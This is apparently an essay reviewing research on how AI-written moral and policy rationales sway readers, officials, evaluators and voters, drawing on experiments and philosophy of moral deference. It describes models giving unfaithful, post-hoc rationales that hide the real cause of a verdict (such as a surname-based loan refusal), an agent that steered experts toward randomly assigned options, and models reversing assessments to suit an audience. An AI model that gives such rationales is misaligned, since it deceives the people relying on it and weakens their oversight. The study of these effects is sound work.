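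A fourth adviser who recommended the opposite option and cited the other value would help distinguish between these explanations. Park and colleagues generated such replies but did not show them to the participants needed for this comparison. With the fourth adviser present, the third should keep most of its 40 percent if people care about shared values, but split it with the fourth if they care only about the decision.

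Many participants may also have wanted the "opposite" option. Someone can value benevolence above achievement and still think the presentation should come first in this case. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a person's questionnaire score may not match the decision they would make.

The first two advisers recommended the same option for different reasons, so comparing them most clearly isolates the effect of citing a shared value. The adviser that cited the participant's own value led by only 1.9 points (95 percent confidence interval, -3.7 to 7.2), so the shared value made little or no detectable difference. This result concerns which adviser people would consult and doesn't directly show whether they would adopt its verdict.

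Participants then considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisers would do. The third adviser lost its lead, and no adviser was significantly ahead. Even though one adviser had argued from their values, participants preferred to use none of them in 12 percent of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, 27 percent when it would draft a message and 38 percent when it would act on the user's behalf. People with a stronger preference for one value over the other were more likely to refuse advice and drafting.

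### Applying rules and making moral decisions

A rationale that cites a rule may appeal to people differently from one that cites a personal value. "The code of conduct forbids this" presents the AI as applying a rule that people made, whereas "this would be wrong" presents it as making its own moral judgment. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) studied how people view AI in these two roles.

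In the final experiment, 302 Americans read about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour in its supply chain. Half read that the company had already adopted outside standards and needed someone to check that it followed them. The rest read that it had no standards yet and needed someone to decide what they should be. Participants then used a slider to show whether they thought an AI called Evalu8 or a human called Everett would produce more ethical outcomes, from 0 (fully favouring Everett) to 100 (fully favouring Evalu8).

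The average was 46.9 for checking compliance and 34.5 for making the moral decisions. People clearly favoured the human for making the decisions but were close to evenly split on checking compliance, where the average was within the margin of error (about 6 points) of the midpoint. When asked why, 35 percent of the compliance group mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18 percent of the decision-making group. In the decision-making group, 52 percent mentioned that moral situations need a human, compared with 33 percent of the compliance group.

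Four earlier experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues found a preference for AI in compliance roles. For example, people were somewhat keener to buy running shoes when an AI, rather than an executive, checked the manufacturer's ethics (4.88 compared with 4.53 on a seven-point scale). But those scenarios mentioned financial incentives to cut corners, which gave the executive a reason to cheat. In the final experiment, the scenario attributed the conflict of interest to "the company", and the preference for AI disappeared.

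The researchers' explanation also failed one of its tests. They told some participants that the AI or executive had previously put profit ahead of ethical guidelines, expecting this to remove the AI's advantage. Participants became much less willing to buy from either, but the AI's advantage stayed at about 0.3 points. Nyilasy and colleagues point out that people still suspected the human of worse motives, so the manipulation may have been too weak.

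These results make it plausible that citing a rule makes an AI's moral verdict more persuasive because the task then looks like following rules. But no participants read a rationale, so the experiments can't be used to estimate the size of that effect. An AI with no ulterior motives can still have the failures that lead to unfaithful rationales. For example, a model may change its verdict when the order of the options changes, even though it gains nothing by doing so.

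### How readers rate AI justifications

People often rate moral reasoning written by AI above that written by humans. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. An earlier comparison with explanations by ordinary people also favoured a GPT model, but by small margins.

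Good ratings do not show that readers found better moral reasons in the text. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommends caution about such comparisons because the questions in Appiah's column are so difficult. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues more specifically that a model's style made its reasoning seem superior in an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. In that study, American adults compared ten pairs of passages without knowing that a model had written one of each pair. University undergraduates wrote the human passages, so the model was also held to a lower standard than Appiah's writing.

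People may respond differently to a justification if they know or suspect that an AI wrote it. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected yes-or-no verdicts and short justifications for 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Another 230 people read samples of these answers, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with its verdict and its justification.

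In a study by Garcia and colleagues, readers agreed more with human writers than with AI about everyday matters, such as when to buy a computer. They agreed more with the AI in dilemmas that required harming someone directly, such as pushing a person off a bridge, but this preference was significant only for the newer of the two models. That model also rejected direct harm more consistently than the human writers did. Because the study scored agreement by averaging readers' answers about the verdict and the justification, readers who also objected to direct harm would have agreed with the model more often even if its reasons were no better.

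The pattern reversed when the researchers sorted the answers by who readers thought had written them. Readers agreed less with answers they attributed to an AI, regardless of who had actually written them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. However, they did not assign these beliefs at random, so readers may instead have attributed answers to an AI because they disliked the arguments.

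Readers tended to disagree with justifications containing words such as "lives" and "save", which often appear when someone weighs costs against benefits. They tended to agree with those containing "murder", as in a statement that murdering innocent people is always wrong. Appealing to a rule may therefore persuade people more than weighing costs and benefits. But words like "lives" are also most common in the dilemmas where people most dislike the proposed action, so readers may have been reacting to the harder cases rather than to the words. The models that wrote the justifications are also old, and newer ones write much better justifications.

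### What a clean test would need

None of these experiments isolates the effect of naming a principle. That requires two texts that give the same verdict for the same reason, only one of which names the principle behind it. For advice against pushing the stranger off the bridge, the versions could look like this:

| Version | Text after "You should not push him" |
|---|---|
| Verdict alone | None |
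| Plain reason | "Pushing him would use his death as the means of saving the others." |
| Reason with principle | The same sentence, introduced by "According to the principle of double effect" |
| Principle alone | "This follows from the principle of double effect." |

The plain reason could begin with a neutral phrase of similar length, so that the two versions differ only in the principle. Each version would also need a counterpart that advises pushing, perhaps on grounds of harm minimisation. The effect of naming the principle is then the difference between two advice effects:

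$$\text{Effect of naming the principle} = \text{Advice effect}_{\text{reason with principle}} - \text{Advice effect}_{\text{plain reason}}$$

Measuring this takes a lot of people, because it combines the uncertainty of four groups. With *n* people in each group and opinion evenly divided, the standard error of the result is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points, an experiment needs that effect to be about 2.8 standard errors, so:

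$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8}{0.10}\right)^2 = 784$$

Four groups of that size add up to more than 3,100 people. The second trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues had about 160 per condition. Having each person judge several dilemmas would reduce the number of people needed and show whether the effect holds beyond a single famous case.

A control group that receives no advice would show which recommendations changed people's judgments and how firmly people held their views beforehand. The analysis should include everyone assigned to a condition, even those who cannot recall the advice. Participants should give their own judgments in private rather than choose an adviser or rate its reasoning.

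The most revealing condition to add would be one in which the AI cites a principle that does not support its verdict. In the footbridge dilemma, for example, it could advise pushing the stranger and cite double effect, which forbids it. If this persuades people as much as citing a principle that does support pushing, they are responding to the principle's name. If it persuades them less, at least some are checking whether the principle fits.

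## When following an AI's moral verdict is misplaced deference

Suppose Maya and Ben have each promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, and each asks a chatbot whether to sell it online for $300 instead. The chatbot tells both to keep the promise because the uncle has stopped looking for another laptop. Both do, Maya because the chatbot told her to and Ben because he sees that his uncle was counting on him. In an experiment, both would count equally toward the measured effect of the advice. But if they later learn that the chatbot recommends whichever option comes first, Ben still has his reason for keeping the promise, while Maya no longer has one.

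Philosophers would say that Maya deferred and Ben did not. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, defines deference by what sustains a belief. Advice can prompt a belief without sustaining it if the person comes to see the reasons for it. Many real cases are mixed. As Landes and colleagues point out, people can change their minds partly because of the reasons and partly because they trust the adviser. People can also follow advice without forming any view about whether it is right, which Howell treats separately from deferring in belief.

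Deference is more or less troubling depending on what the person takes on trust. Howell sees little wrong with relying on a scientist about whether an animal can suffer and then deciding for oneself whether to eat it. He is more uneasy about someone who asks a priest how to balance honesty against honouring their parents, even though the priest is only weighing values the person already holds. He is most troubled by someone who adopts a new value because the priest endorses it.

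A reader who is given a rationale may still defer, because people can take reasons on trust too. Someone might accept that the principle of double effect forbids pushing a stranger off a bridge without knowing what the principle is. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, treat passing on reasons as a form of testimony, and respond to Tobias Steinig's view that it is argument or instruction. Either way, a reader who has not judged the reasons still depends on the AI.

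### What deference leaves out

The philosopher Alison Hills made one of the best-known objections to moral deference in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). One of her examples is Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking further, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that it is wrong, and she accepts this. Hills allows that people can gain moral knowledge this way. What Eleanor lacks is moral understanding, which Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes as a set of six abilities. A person who understands why eating meat is wrong can:

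- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong
- explain it in her own words
- reach the verdict from the reasons
- reach the right verdict in a similar case from similar reasons
- give the right reasons when told the verdict
- give the right reasons for the verdict in a similar case

A rationale tells Eleanor the reasons, but she can repeat them without understanding them. Hills compares understanding to practical know-how, which people usually need practice to develop. She thinks understanding matters because it helps people judge new cases, and because an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but on Hills's account his action lacks moral worth.

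Howell thinks a lack of understanding does not fully explain what is wrong with moral deference. He imagines an app called Google Morals that reliably answers moral questions, and a user called Urkel who has mastered ethical theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks the app basic questions, such as whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, and can work out and explain everything else from its answers. He has most of the abilities on Hills's list, but Howell thinks his beliefs are cut off from his character. A person can learn from an app that suffering is bad without coming to care about it, whereas a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives support one another.

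Hills replies that other ways of forming moral beliefs can have the same fault. Someone may "just see" that helping the needy is right and still not care much. A belief taken on trust may also fit well with a person's other beliefs, and can be a first step towards the integration Howell wants.

Neither Howell nor Hills concludes that people should never defer. Howell criticizes the person who defers but accepts that deferring may be the right thing to do. Hills compares moral judgment to drinking in moderation. A temperate person stops at one glass of wine, but someone who cannot stop should not try to imitate him. Likewise, someone with poor moral judgment may do better to follow good advice.

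### When deferring is the better choice

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that moral deference is an ordinary and sensible part of life. In one example, Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new girl in her class. They say they are only teasing, but Susan suspects bullying. She knows that she tends to excuse her friends and might overreact if she tried to correct for this, so she asks someone she trusts. Other people may also be better at certain moral distinctions, just as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Someone who grew up with many siblings, for instance, may be better at noticing unfairness.

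Sliwa thinks the disturbing examples mislead us about deference. If a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child, the problem is that he did not already know. Since he has failed to work it out, he is right to listen to his friend.

*Moral Deference* goes further and argues that deferring is sometimes a duty, because people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. If someone judges a certain kind of question correctly 70 percent of the time, deferring to an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time would cut her risk of error from 30 to 10 percent. Deferring to one who is right 60 percent of the time would raise it to 40 percent.

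This defence therefore supports deferring to an AI only on questions that it judges better than the user does. Susan's own bias could affect a chatbot's advice, because she would be the one describing the pranks, and models can change their verdicts when the same story is told from another point of view. She might still take the advice as independent, since a chatbot has no friends to protect or wedding to pay for and so seems a good adviser for someone worried about self-interest.

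Deference is misplaced when someone lets an AI's verdict settle a moral question without good evidence that the AI judges such questions better than they do. A fluent rationale can hide this mistake by making the person feel they have examined the matter. They could try to get that evidence by establishing the AI's track record. Howell notes that a person who judges some moral questions well can test an adviser on those and then rely on it for others. This is harder with a chatbot whose verdicts vary with the order of the options, because a good record with one order may not carry over to another.

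### The argument that unfaithfulness is harmless

Ben's case suggests that an unfaithful rationale need not matter at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a fact counts in favour of an option does not depend on who mentions it or why.
2. A reader who weighs the stated reasons bases her judgment on those reasons, and gives no weight to the AI's having reached a verdict.
3. How the AI reached its verdict therefore makes no difference to whether her judgment is well founded.

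Landes and colleagues use similar reasoning to answer the objection that language models produce text without any concern for truth. They argue that this doesn't matter to a reader who evaluates the reasons herself, since people can learn from a good argument even when they think the speaker is lying. If the uncle really has stopped looking for another laptop, Ben has a reason to keep his promise, even if the chatbot chose its verdict because of the listing order.

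The argument is sound for readers like Ben, but many readers may be more like Maya, especially if Landes and colleagues are right that people only check whether advice "seems good enough". Some participants in the Russian conformity experiment thought the AI had moral norms built into it. Someone who believes this has a reason to accept the AI's verdict regardless of the argument given for it.

A reader who does weigh every stated reason can still go wrong because of what the rationale omits. The self-interested advice about the laptop that GPT-4o wrote for Landes and colleagues never mentioned the seller's promise. Participants had just read the dilemma, so they could recall the promise themselves. A person asking about something less familiar, such as a dying relative's treatment, may not know what is missing. Faithful rationales can omit things too, but a rationale written to defend a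 fixed verdict is more likely to leave out whatever counts against that verdict.

### How much a convincing case should change a reader's mind

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to argue for keeping the promise, it wrote a fluent case for that too. By Bayes' rule, a model's good argument for one option is weak evidence that the option is right if the model can argue well for either.

Suppose a model can write a convincing case for 95 percent of right verdicts and 90 percent of wrong ones, and a reader initially thinks that a verdict has a 50 percent chance of being right. On a contested moral question, "right" can mean the verdict that the reader would reach after considering everything relevant. Once she has seen a convincing case, the probability becomes:

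$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{convincing})=\frac{0.95\times0.5}{0.95\times0.5+0.90\times0.5}\approx0.514$$

Out of 100 right verdicts and 100 wrong ones, 95 right and 90 wrong would come with a convincing case. About 51 percent of the verdicts with a convincing case would therefore be right, compared with 50 percent of all verdicts, so a convincing case should barely change the reader's confidence. If she was 80 percent sure the verdict was right before reading the case, she should be about 81 percent sure afterward.

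She would learn more from an unconvincing case. Such a case would accompany 5 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones, so her confidence should fall from 50 to 33 percent. Landes and colleagues likewise found that absurd reasons put people off, which was a sensible reaction to a model that can normally give much better ones.

The result depends mainly on how often the model can make a wrong verdict look right:

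| Wrong verdicts with a convincing case | Chance that a verdict with a convincing case is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 51% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 95% |

These rates are invented, but the same calculation works with real ones. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, half of the answers were wrong, and an answer that people accepted after reading a post-hoc explanation had a 56 percent chance of being right. Accepting an answer is not quite the same as finding its explanation convincing, but the figure suggests that the example is not far-fetched.

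The table also shows why faithfulness can matter to a careful reader. If a model rejects a loan applicant because of her surname and says so, nobody will find the rationale convincing. An unfaithful rationale would give a respectable reason instead, and the reader would have no warning that the verdict was wrong. Faithful rationales would expose some wrong verdicts, which would move the model down the table and make its convincing rationales stronger evidence that its verdicts are right.

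The calculation assumes that the reader notices only that the case is convincing, but she can learn much more by checking what it contains. A rationale deserves more weight when the model could not easily have written an equally good one for the opposite verdict. Suppose the chatbot has access to Ben's messages and points out that he had already promised the laptop to a cousin. Ben can look up the message, and the chatbot could not have pointed to a real one if he had never made the promise. A rationale also deserves weight when it raises a consideration that the reader had overlooked and can now judge for herself. It deserves the least when it repeats familiar arguments about a dilemma that has such arguments on both sides, such as the trolley problem.

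### Predicting the next verdict

An unfaithful rationale does further harm when people have to deal with the same system again. If a bank's model rejects a loan applicant and the stated reason is high debt, she may spend a year paying off her debts and then reapply. If her surname caused the rejection, the model may well reject her again. High debt may have been a good reason to refuse the loan, but she could not learn from it what would change the decision.

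Questioning the model would not necessarily reveal the problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tested whether models could defend their moral reasoning against critical questions. The models defended it capably and tended to qualify their verdicts instead of switching sides. Yet the same models had failed tests of whether their moral verdicts were coherent, so their ability to defend a verdict did not mean they could keep it stable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and need not have a stable one of their own.

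None of this matters for Ben's single decision about the laptop. It would matter if he let the chatbot answer his messages or settle disputes for him, because he would then be relying on verdicts he had not yet seen.

### Why people defer and look away

Some reasons for deferring are good, such as Susan's doubts about her own impartiality, but others have little to do with the quality of the advice. A recommendation may let people escape an unpleasant choice, as Krügel and colleagues suggest, and it also gives them something else to blame. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers. Describing an AI as an employee reduced the accountability that managers assigned to individuals for errors by 9 percentage points and raised the AI's share by 8. Managers also caught 18 percent fewer errors when the AI was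 described this way.

People may also prefer not to know why an AI reached its verdict. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as loan officers for a private American lender issuing real $10,000 loans. An AI had rated one unemployed borrower as low risk and another as high risk. Under Chan's (2025) preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, participants could follow the AI and approve only one loan, or override it and approve both. Some would earn a bonus that depended on repayment.

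In Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80 percent of participants chose to see borrowers' risk ratings, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation of them. Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the ratings and more likely to avoid the explanations. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than participants with neutral pay. This gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender.

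Chan interprets this as willful ignorance. Participants who learned that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override it, so an explanation could cost them money or leave them feeling guilty. The comparison with arbitrary details supports this, because people who merely disliked reading explanations would have skipped those too. But a 10-point gap cannot account for most of the skipping, since more than half of participants skipped the explanation overall.

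A second experiment suggests that people also underestimate how useful an explanation can be. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap had caused the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now discount the label if the gap had caused it. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 percent. It rose only when Chan explained this reasoning to them, and then by 23.7 percent.

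The explanations in the main experiment could reveal that race and gender had affected the rating. If participants had instead been offered a fluent rationale that mentioned only the borrower's finances, they would not have had to choose whether to learn about the bias, because they could have read the rationale without learning about it. A loan officer who wants to follow a profitable recommendation with a clear conscience would have good reason to prefer such a rationale.

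People do not always accept AI recommendations readily. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026).

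## Rationales for policy and administrative decisions

Suppose a city council uses an AI system to help award housing grants, and the system recommends refusing one family. The official may read the system's reasons before deciding. The family reads the reasons in the refusal letter and decides whether to appeal. Before the next election, a resident may read an AI-written argument that the council should stop giving grants. An unfaithful rationale could lead the official to a wrong decision, discourage the family from appealing, or change the resident's vote. These readers differ in what they can check. The family knows its own income, the official has seen many other applications, and the resident may know nothing about the grants beyond what is in the argument.

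Researchers have mostly measured whether citizens trust a decision, whether officials and other evaluators decide well, and whether voters change their opinions. A rationale can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another.

### Citizens who receive a decision

The Dutch police have an online tool that assesses reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops, and advises some people not to file a report. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues tested a mock version of it in two survey experiments, published in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025). In the first, with 717 people, the explanations described the tool's general procedure, gave a reason for the specific recommendation, or did both. Every kind of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added instructions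 for getting the outcome the person wanted. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021), an early summary of the same experiments, describes the effect of these instructions as limited but real.

The team's accounts of the first experiment do not quite agree. ALGOPOL's *Research into Value-Sensitive and Transparent Algorithmization in the Police* (2021), a news item from the research project, reports that giving a specific reason had a substantial effect on trust, while describing the procedure had only a small one. The later summary reports little variation between types of explanation. The published article suggests that citizens may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, an unfaithful rationale would earn as much trust as a faithful one.

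ALGOPOL also gives examples of specific reasons that the researchers wrote for the real tool, such as that the police system lists the web shop as "trustworthy" or that the person had not waited long enough before reporting. Before the rewrite, 72 percent of people whom the tool advised not to report did so anyway. ALGOPOL suggests that specific reasons could reduce this to 9.4 percent, the figure from the experiment. But the experiment was a survey whose participants had lost nothing, whereas many users of the real tool have presumably lost money and want the police to act.

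Fewer reports would not necessarily be an improvement either. A shop on a list of trustworthy sellers can still cheat a customer, and if the customer accepts the advice, the police may never hear about it. Everyone in the experiments saw the same recommendation, so the researchers could not test whether explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

The same gap affects research on decisions with higher stakes. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested two scenarios, a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and suspected welfare fraud, where they have more. He compared two forms of transparency, making the algorithm accessible and explaining its decision. Explanations had the larger effect on trust and also partly raised trust in the human decision-maker, though the effects were not consistent across scenarios. A convincing rationale from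 a machine may therefore lend credibility to an official who has barely looked at the case.

Fang and colleagues repeated the study in China in 2025. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Explanations again raised trust, but accessibility also mattered, unlike in the original. Studies in two countries therefore support the finding that explanations raise trust, but it remains unclear how much opening the algorithm to inspection matters by comparison. Neither study tested whether the algorithm deserved the extra trust.

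In an invented example, an agency refuses grants to 1,000 families, 100 of them wrongly. When it gives no reasons, 40 percent of families appeal, whether the refusal was right or wrong. When it adds fluent rationales, the share falls to 25 percent in both groups. The agency then receives 150 fewer appeals, 15 of which would have come from families it wrongly refused. If every justified appeal succeeds, the rationales leave 15 more families without a grant they should have received, even though the drop in appeals looks like a success.

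Faithful reasons could make wrong refusals easier to catch, because applicants know facts about themselves that nobody else in the process may have checked. If a model misreads an applicant's income, he can spot the mistake when the refusal letter gives the figure, but not when it only mentions a "weak overall financial profile".

### Evaluators choosing which proposals go forward

The best evidence on people who decide with AI advice comes from a field experiment at MIT Solve, an organisation that funds projects with a social purpose. For *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve's directors to study the screening of 48 real proposals for a 2024 health equity competition. The 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 community volunteers) made 3,002 decisions on whether a proposal was good enough to reach the next stage.

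Evaluators judged proposals without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or with that recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of these three conditions. They warned that the rationales were plausible but not necessarily faithful, and did not compare them with faithful ones.

In this early version of the paper, evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal when they had AI advice, with or without a rationale. The rationale made no difference when the AI recommended passing a proposal, or failing it on an objective criterion that evaluators could check against facts. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if the AI gave reasons. As with the exam questions and moles, it seemed to matter whether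 people could check the stated reasons.

Experts and volunteers responded in the same way. But the researchers counted MIT Solve's employees, financial sponsors and reviewers as experts. A sponsor may not know much about health care, so this definition weakens the evidence that expertise doesn't help.

The conclusions about decision quality changed between versions of the paper. In the 2025 conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane and colleagues reported that evaluators who received an AI recommendation, with or without a rationale, did better than those without AI. Rationales increased agreement with the AI but did not improve quality beyond what the bare recommendation achieved. In the latest version, which Wright (2026) describes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the bare recommendation improved decisions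 but the recommendation with a rationale did not, even though evaluators followed it more often.

The two versions contradict each other less than they appear to. If the rationale reduced the benefit of the AI's advice without eliminating it, a modest change in the analysis could determine whether the remaining benefit was statistically significant. Also, a significant improvement in one condition but not in another does not prove that the two conditions differed. The firmer finding is that rationales increased compliance without improving decisions. The stronger claim that rationales made decisions worse needs a replication, because the conclusion about decision quality changed between versions.

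More compliance can leave the quality of decisions unchanged, or reduce it, if people stop correcting the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI recommends rejecting 100 proposals, and 70 of those rejections are right.

| Invented example | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right rejections that evaluators follow (of 70) | 56 | 62 |
| Wrong rejections that evaluators overrule (of 30) | 12 | 4 |
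| AI recommendations followed | 74 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 66 |

Lane and colleagues, as quoted by Wright, argue that rationales worked "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Evaluators became particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, so they turned away more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

The imbalance between rejections and approvals makes sense because a rationale for rejecting a proposal only has to name one serious flaw, while a rationale for passing it has to show that nothing important is wrong. The imbalance is also harmful at this stage of a competition, because someone will examine a weak proposal again in the next round if it passes, but nobody will reconsider a good one that evaluators reject.

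The early version also used mouse tracking to study how closely people examined the advice. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more often were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were shown a rationale. People who already doubted the recommendation may have clicked more to look for grounds to reject it, so this does not establish that reading the rationale closely led them to overrule the AI.

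"Correct" in this experiment means agreeing with the expert panel. That is a reasonable standard for whether a proposal meets the entry requirements, but less so for whether it is original or promising, where the rationales had the most influence. An evaluator who disagreed with the panel on a subjective criterion may have had good reasons.

### Analysts advising on a policy

Some decisions have several defensible answers, so following the AI is not necessarily an error. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, studied 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Each analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. For each of four choices about how to do the analysis, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would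 favour.

A coin flip determined which option the agent argued for, and participants did not know about the flip. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. Its rationale was therefore close to a pure example of an unfaithful one.

Participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time on the four analytical choices, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The agent's leaning changed support for an option by 72 points and made participants 53 points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. These effects are larger than those of a bare recommendation in the trolley experiments by Krügel and colleagues, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to show much about the effect of giving reasons. Herdağdelen and colleagues had no group whose agent stated a preference without arguing for it.

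The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a smaller effect (17 points), which was not statistically significant. The agent seems to have influenced recommendations mainly through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, its leanings on those choices correctly predicted 82 percent of participants' final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. People can therefore draw their own conclusion from an analysis and still be steered to it by the agent's randomly assigned leanings.

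Their explanations did not reveal this. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A minister reading these experts' reports would see human-sounding reasons, with no sign that an AI had supplied them or could just as easily have supplied the opposite ones.

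Some governments already use chatbots for this kind of work. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions* (Marsh, 2026) describes Redbox, a British government tool for research and document summaries, which had more than 6,000 users in summer 2025. The government began winding it down that autumn as departments moved to commercial tools. Marsh also describes tests by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, using prompts like those officials might write. In some cases, naming a different politician as the audience reversed a model's assessment of the evidence, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. These small tests show that such reversals are possible but do not establish how often they occur.

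### Officials who already have a view

Police officers seem to be harder to influence. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen asked 124 Dutch officers where they would go to intercept suspects fleeing a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI recommended one of two places. Interviews with other officers had established which place fitted professional intuition. For the robbery, this was the place near the highway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars.

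Half the recommendations came with an explanation. The explanation for going to the highway was that "suspects of robberies often flee via the highway", and the explanation for the other place was that going there would stop the suspects from escaping into the next town. Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

| The AI's recommendation | Trust without explanation | Trust with explanation |
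|---|---|---|
| Fitted professional intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Conflicted with it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Selten and colleagues found that officers trusted the AI significantly more when it agreed with them, but explanations had no significant effect. Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points on average (95 percent confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40), so they could have a modest effect, though probably not a large one.

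The averages weakly suggest that an explanation helps only when the AI disagrees with the officer, but the difference between the two rows could easily be due to chance. The pattern would fit one interpretation of the Russian conformity experiment, that reasons matter most when a verdict without them looks like a mistake. The explanations were also single sentences about things police officers know better than most people. A long rationale about an unfamiliar subject, like those at MIT Solve, might have more influence.

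Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not blindly follow AI and can correct some of its mistakes. But they also point out that officers will not correct a mistake that matches their own bias.

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) used three Dutch experiments to test for automation bias, a tendency to defer to machines more than to people. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The prediction was the same for everyone, but it came from an algorithm for some and a human expert for others. Automation bias would lead people to follow the algorithm more often. They found no evidence of this in the first study, with 605 citizens, or in the two that followed.

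Their second study, with 904 citizens, also varied the ethnic background of the person the decision was about. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about that person's group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in the third study, with 1,345 civil servants.

The third study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality to make predictions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but they compared civil servants after the scandal with citizens before it, so the difference could equally come from training or from the kind of people who become civil servants.

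These results do not contradict those from MIT Solve. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow a machine more than a human expert, so someone who follows both too readily would show no automation bias on this measure. They also varied who gave the advice, not whether it came with reasons. Their second study suggests one way an unfaithful rationale could do particular harm. An official inclined to suspect an applicant because of his ethnicity might hesitate to act on that alone, but a rationale about missing paperwork would give the official an acceptable reason to act. None of the three studies tested this.

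### Voters reading an argument for a policy

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) studied how AI-written arguments affect opinions on policy, and whether telling people the source changes that effect. They had GPT-4o write one message in favour of each of four proposals, on climate geoengineering, importing medicines, paying college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. The messages used evidence and expert endorsements, and the researchers corrected any factual errors.

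Each of 1,601 Americans rated their support for one proposal from 0 to 100, read the message and rated their support again. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it made no significant difference:

| Comparison | Difference in final support | 95 percent confidence interval |
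|---|---|---|
| AI label compared with no label | +0.11 points | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label compared with human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to 0.80 |

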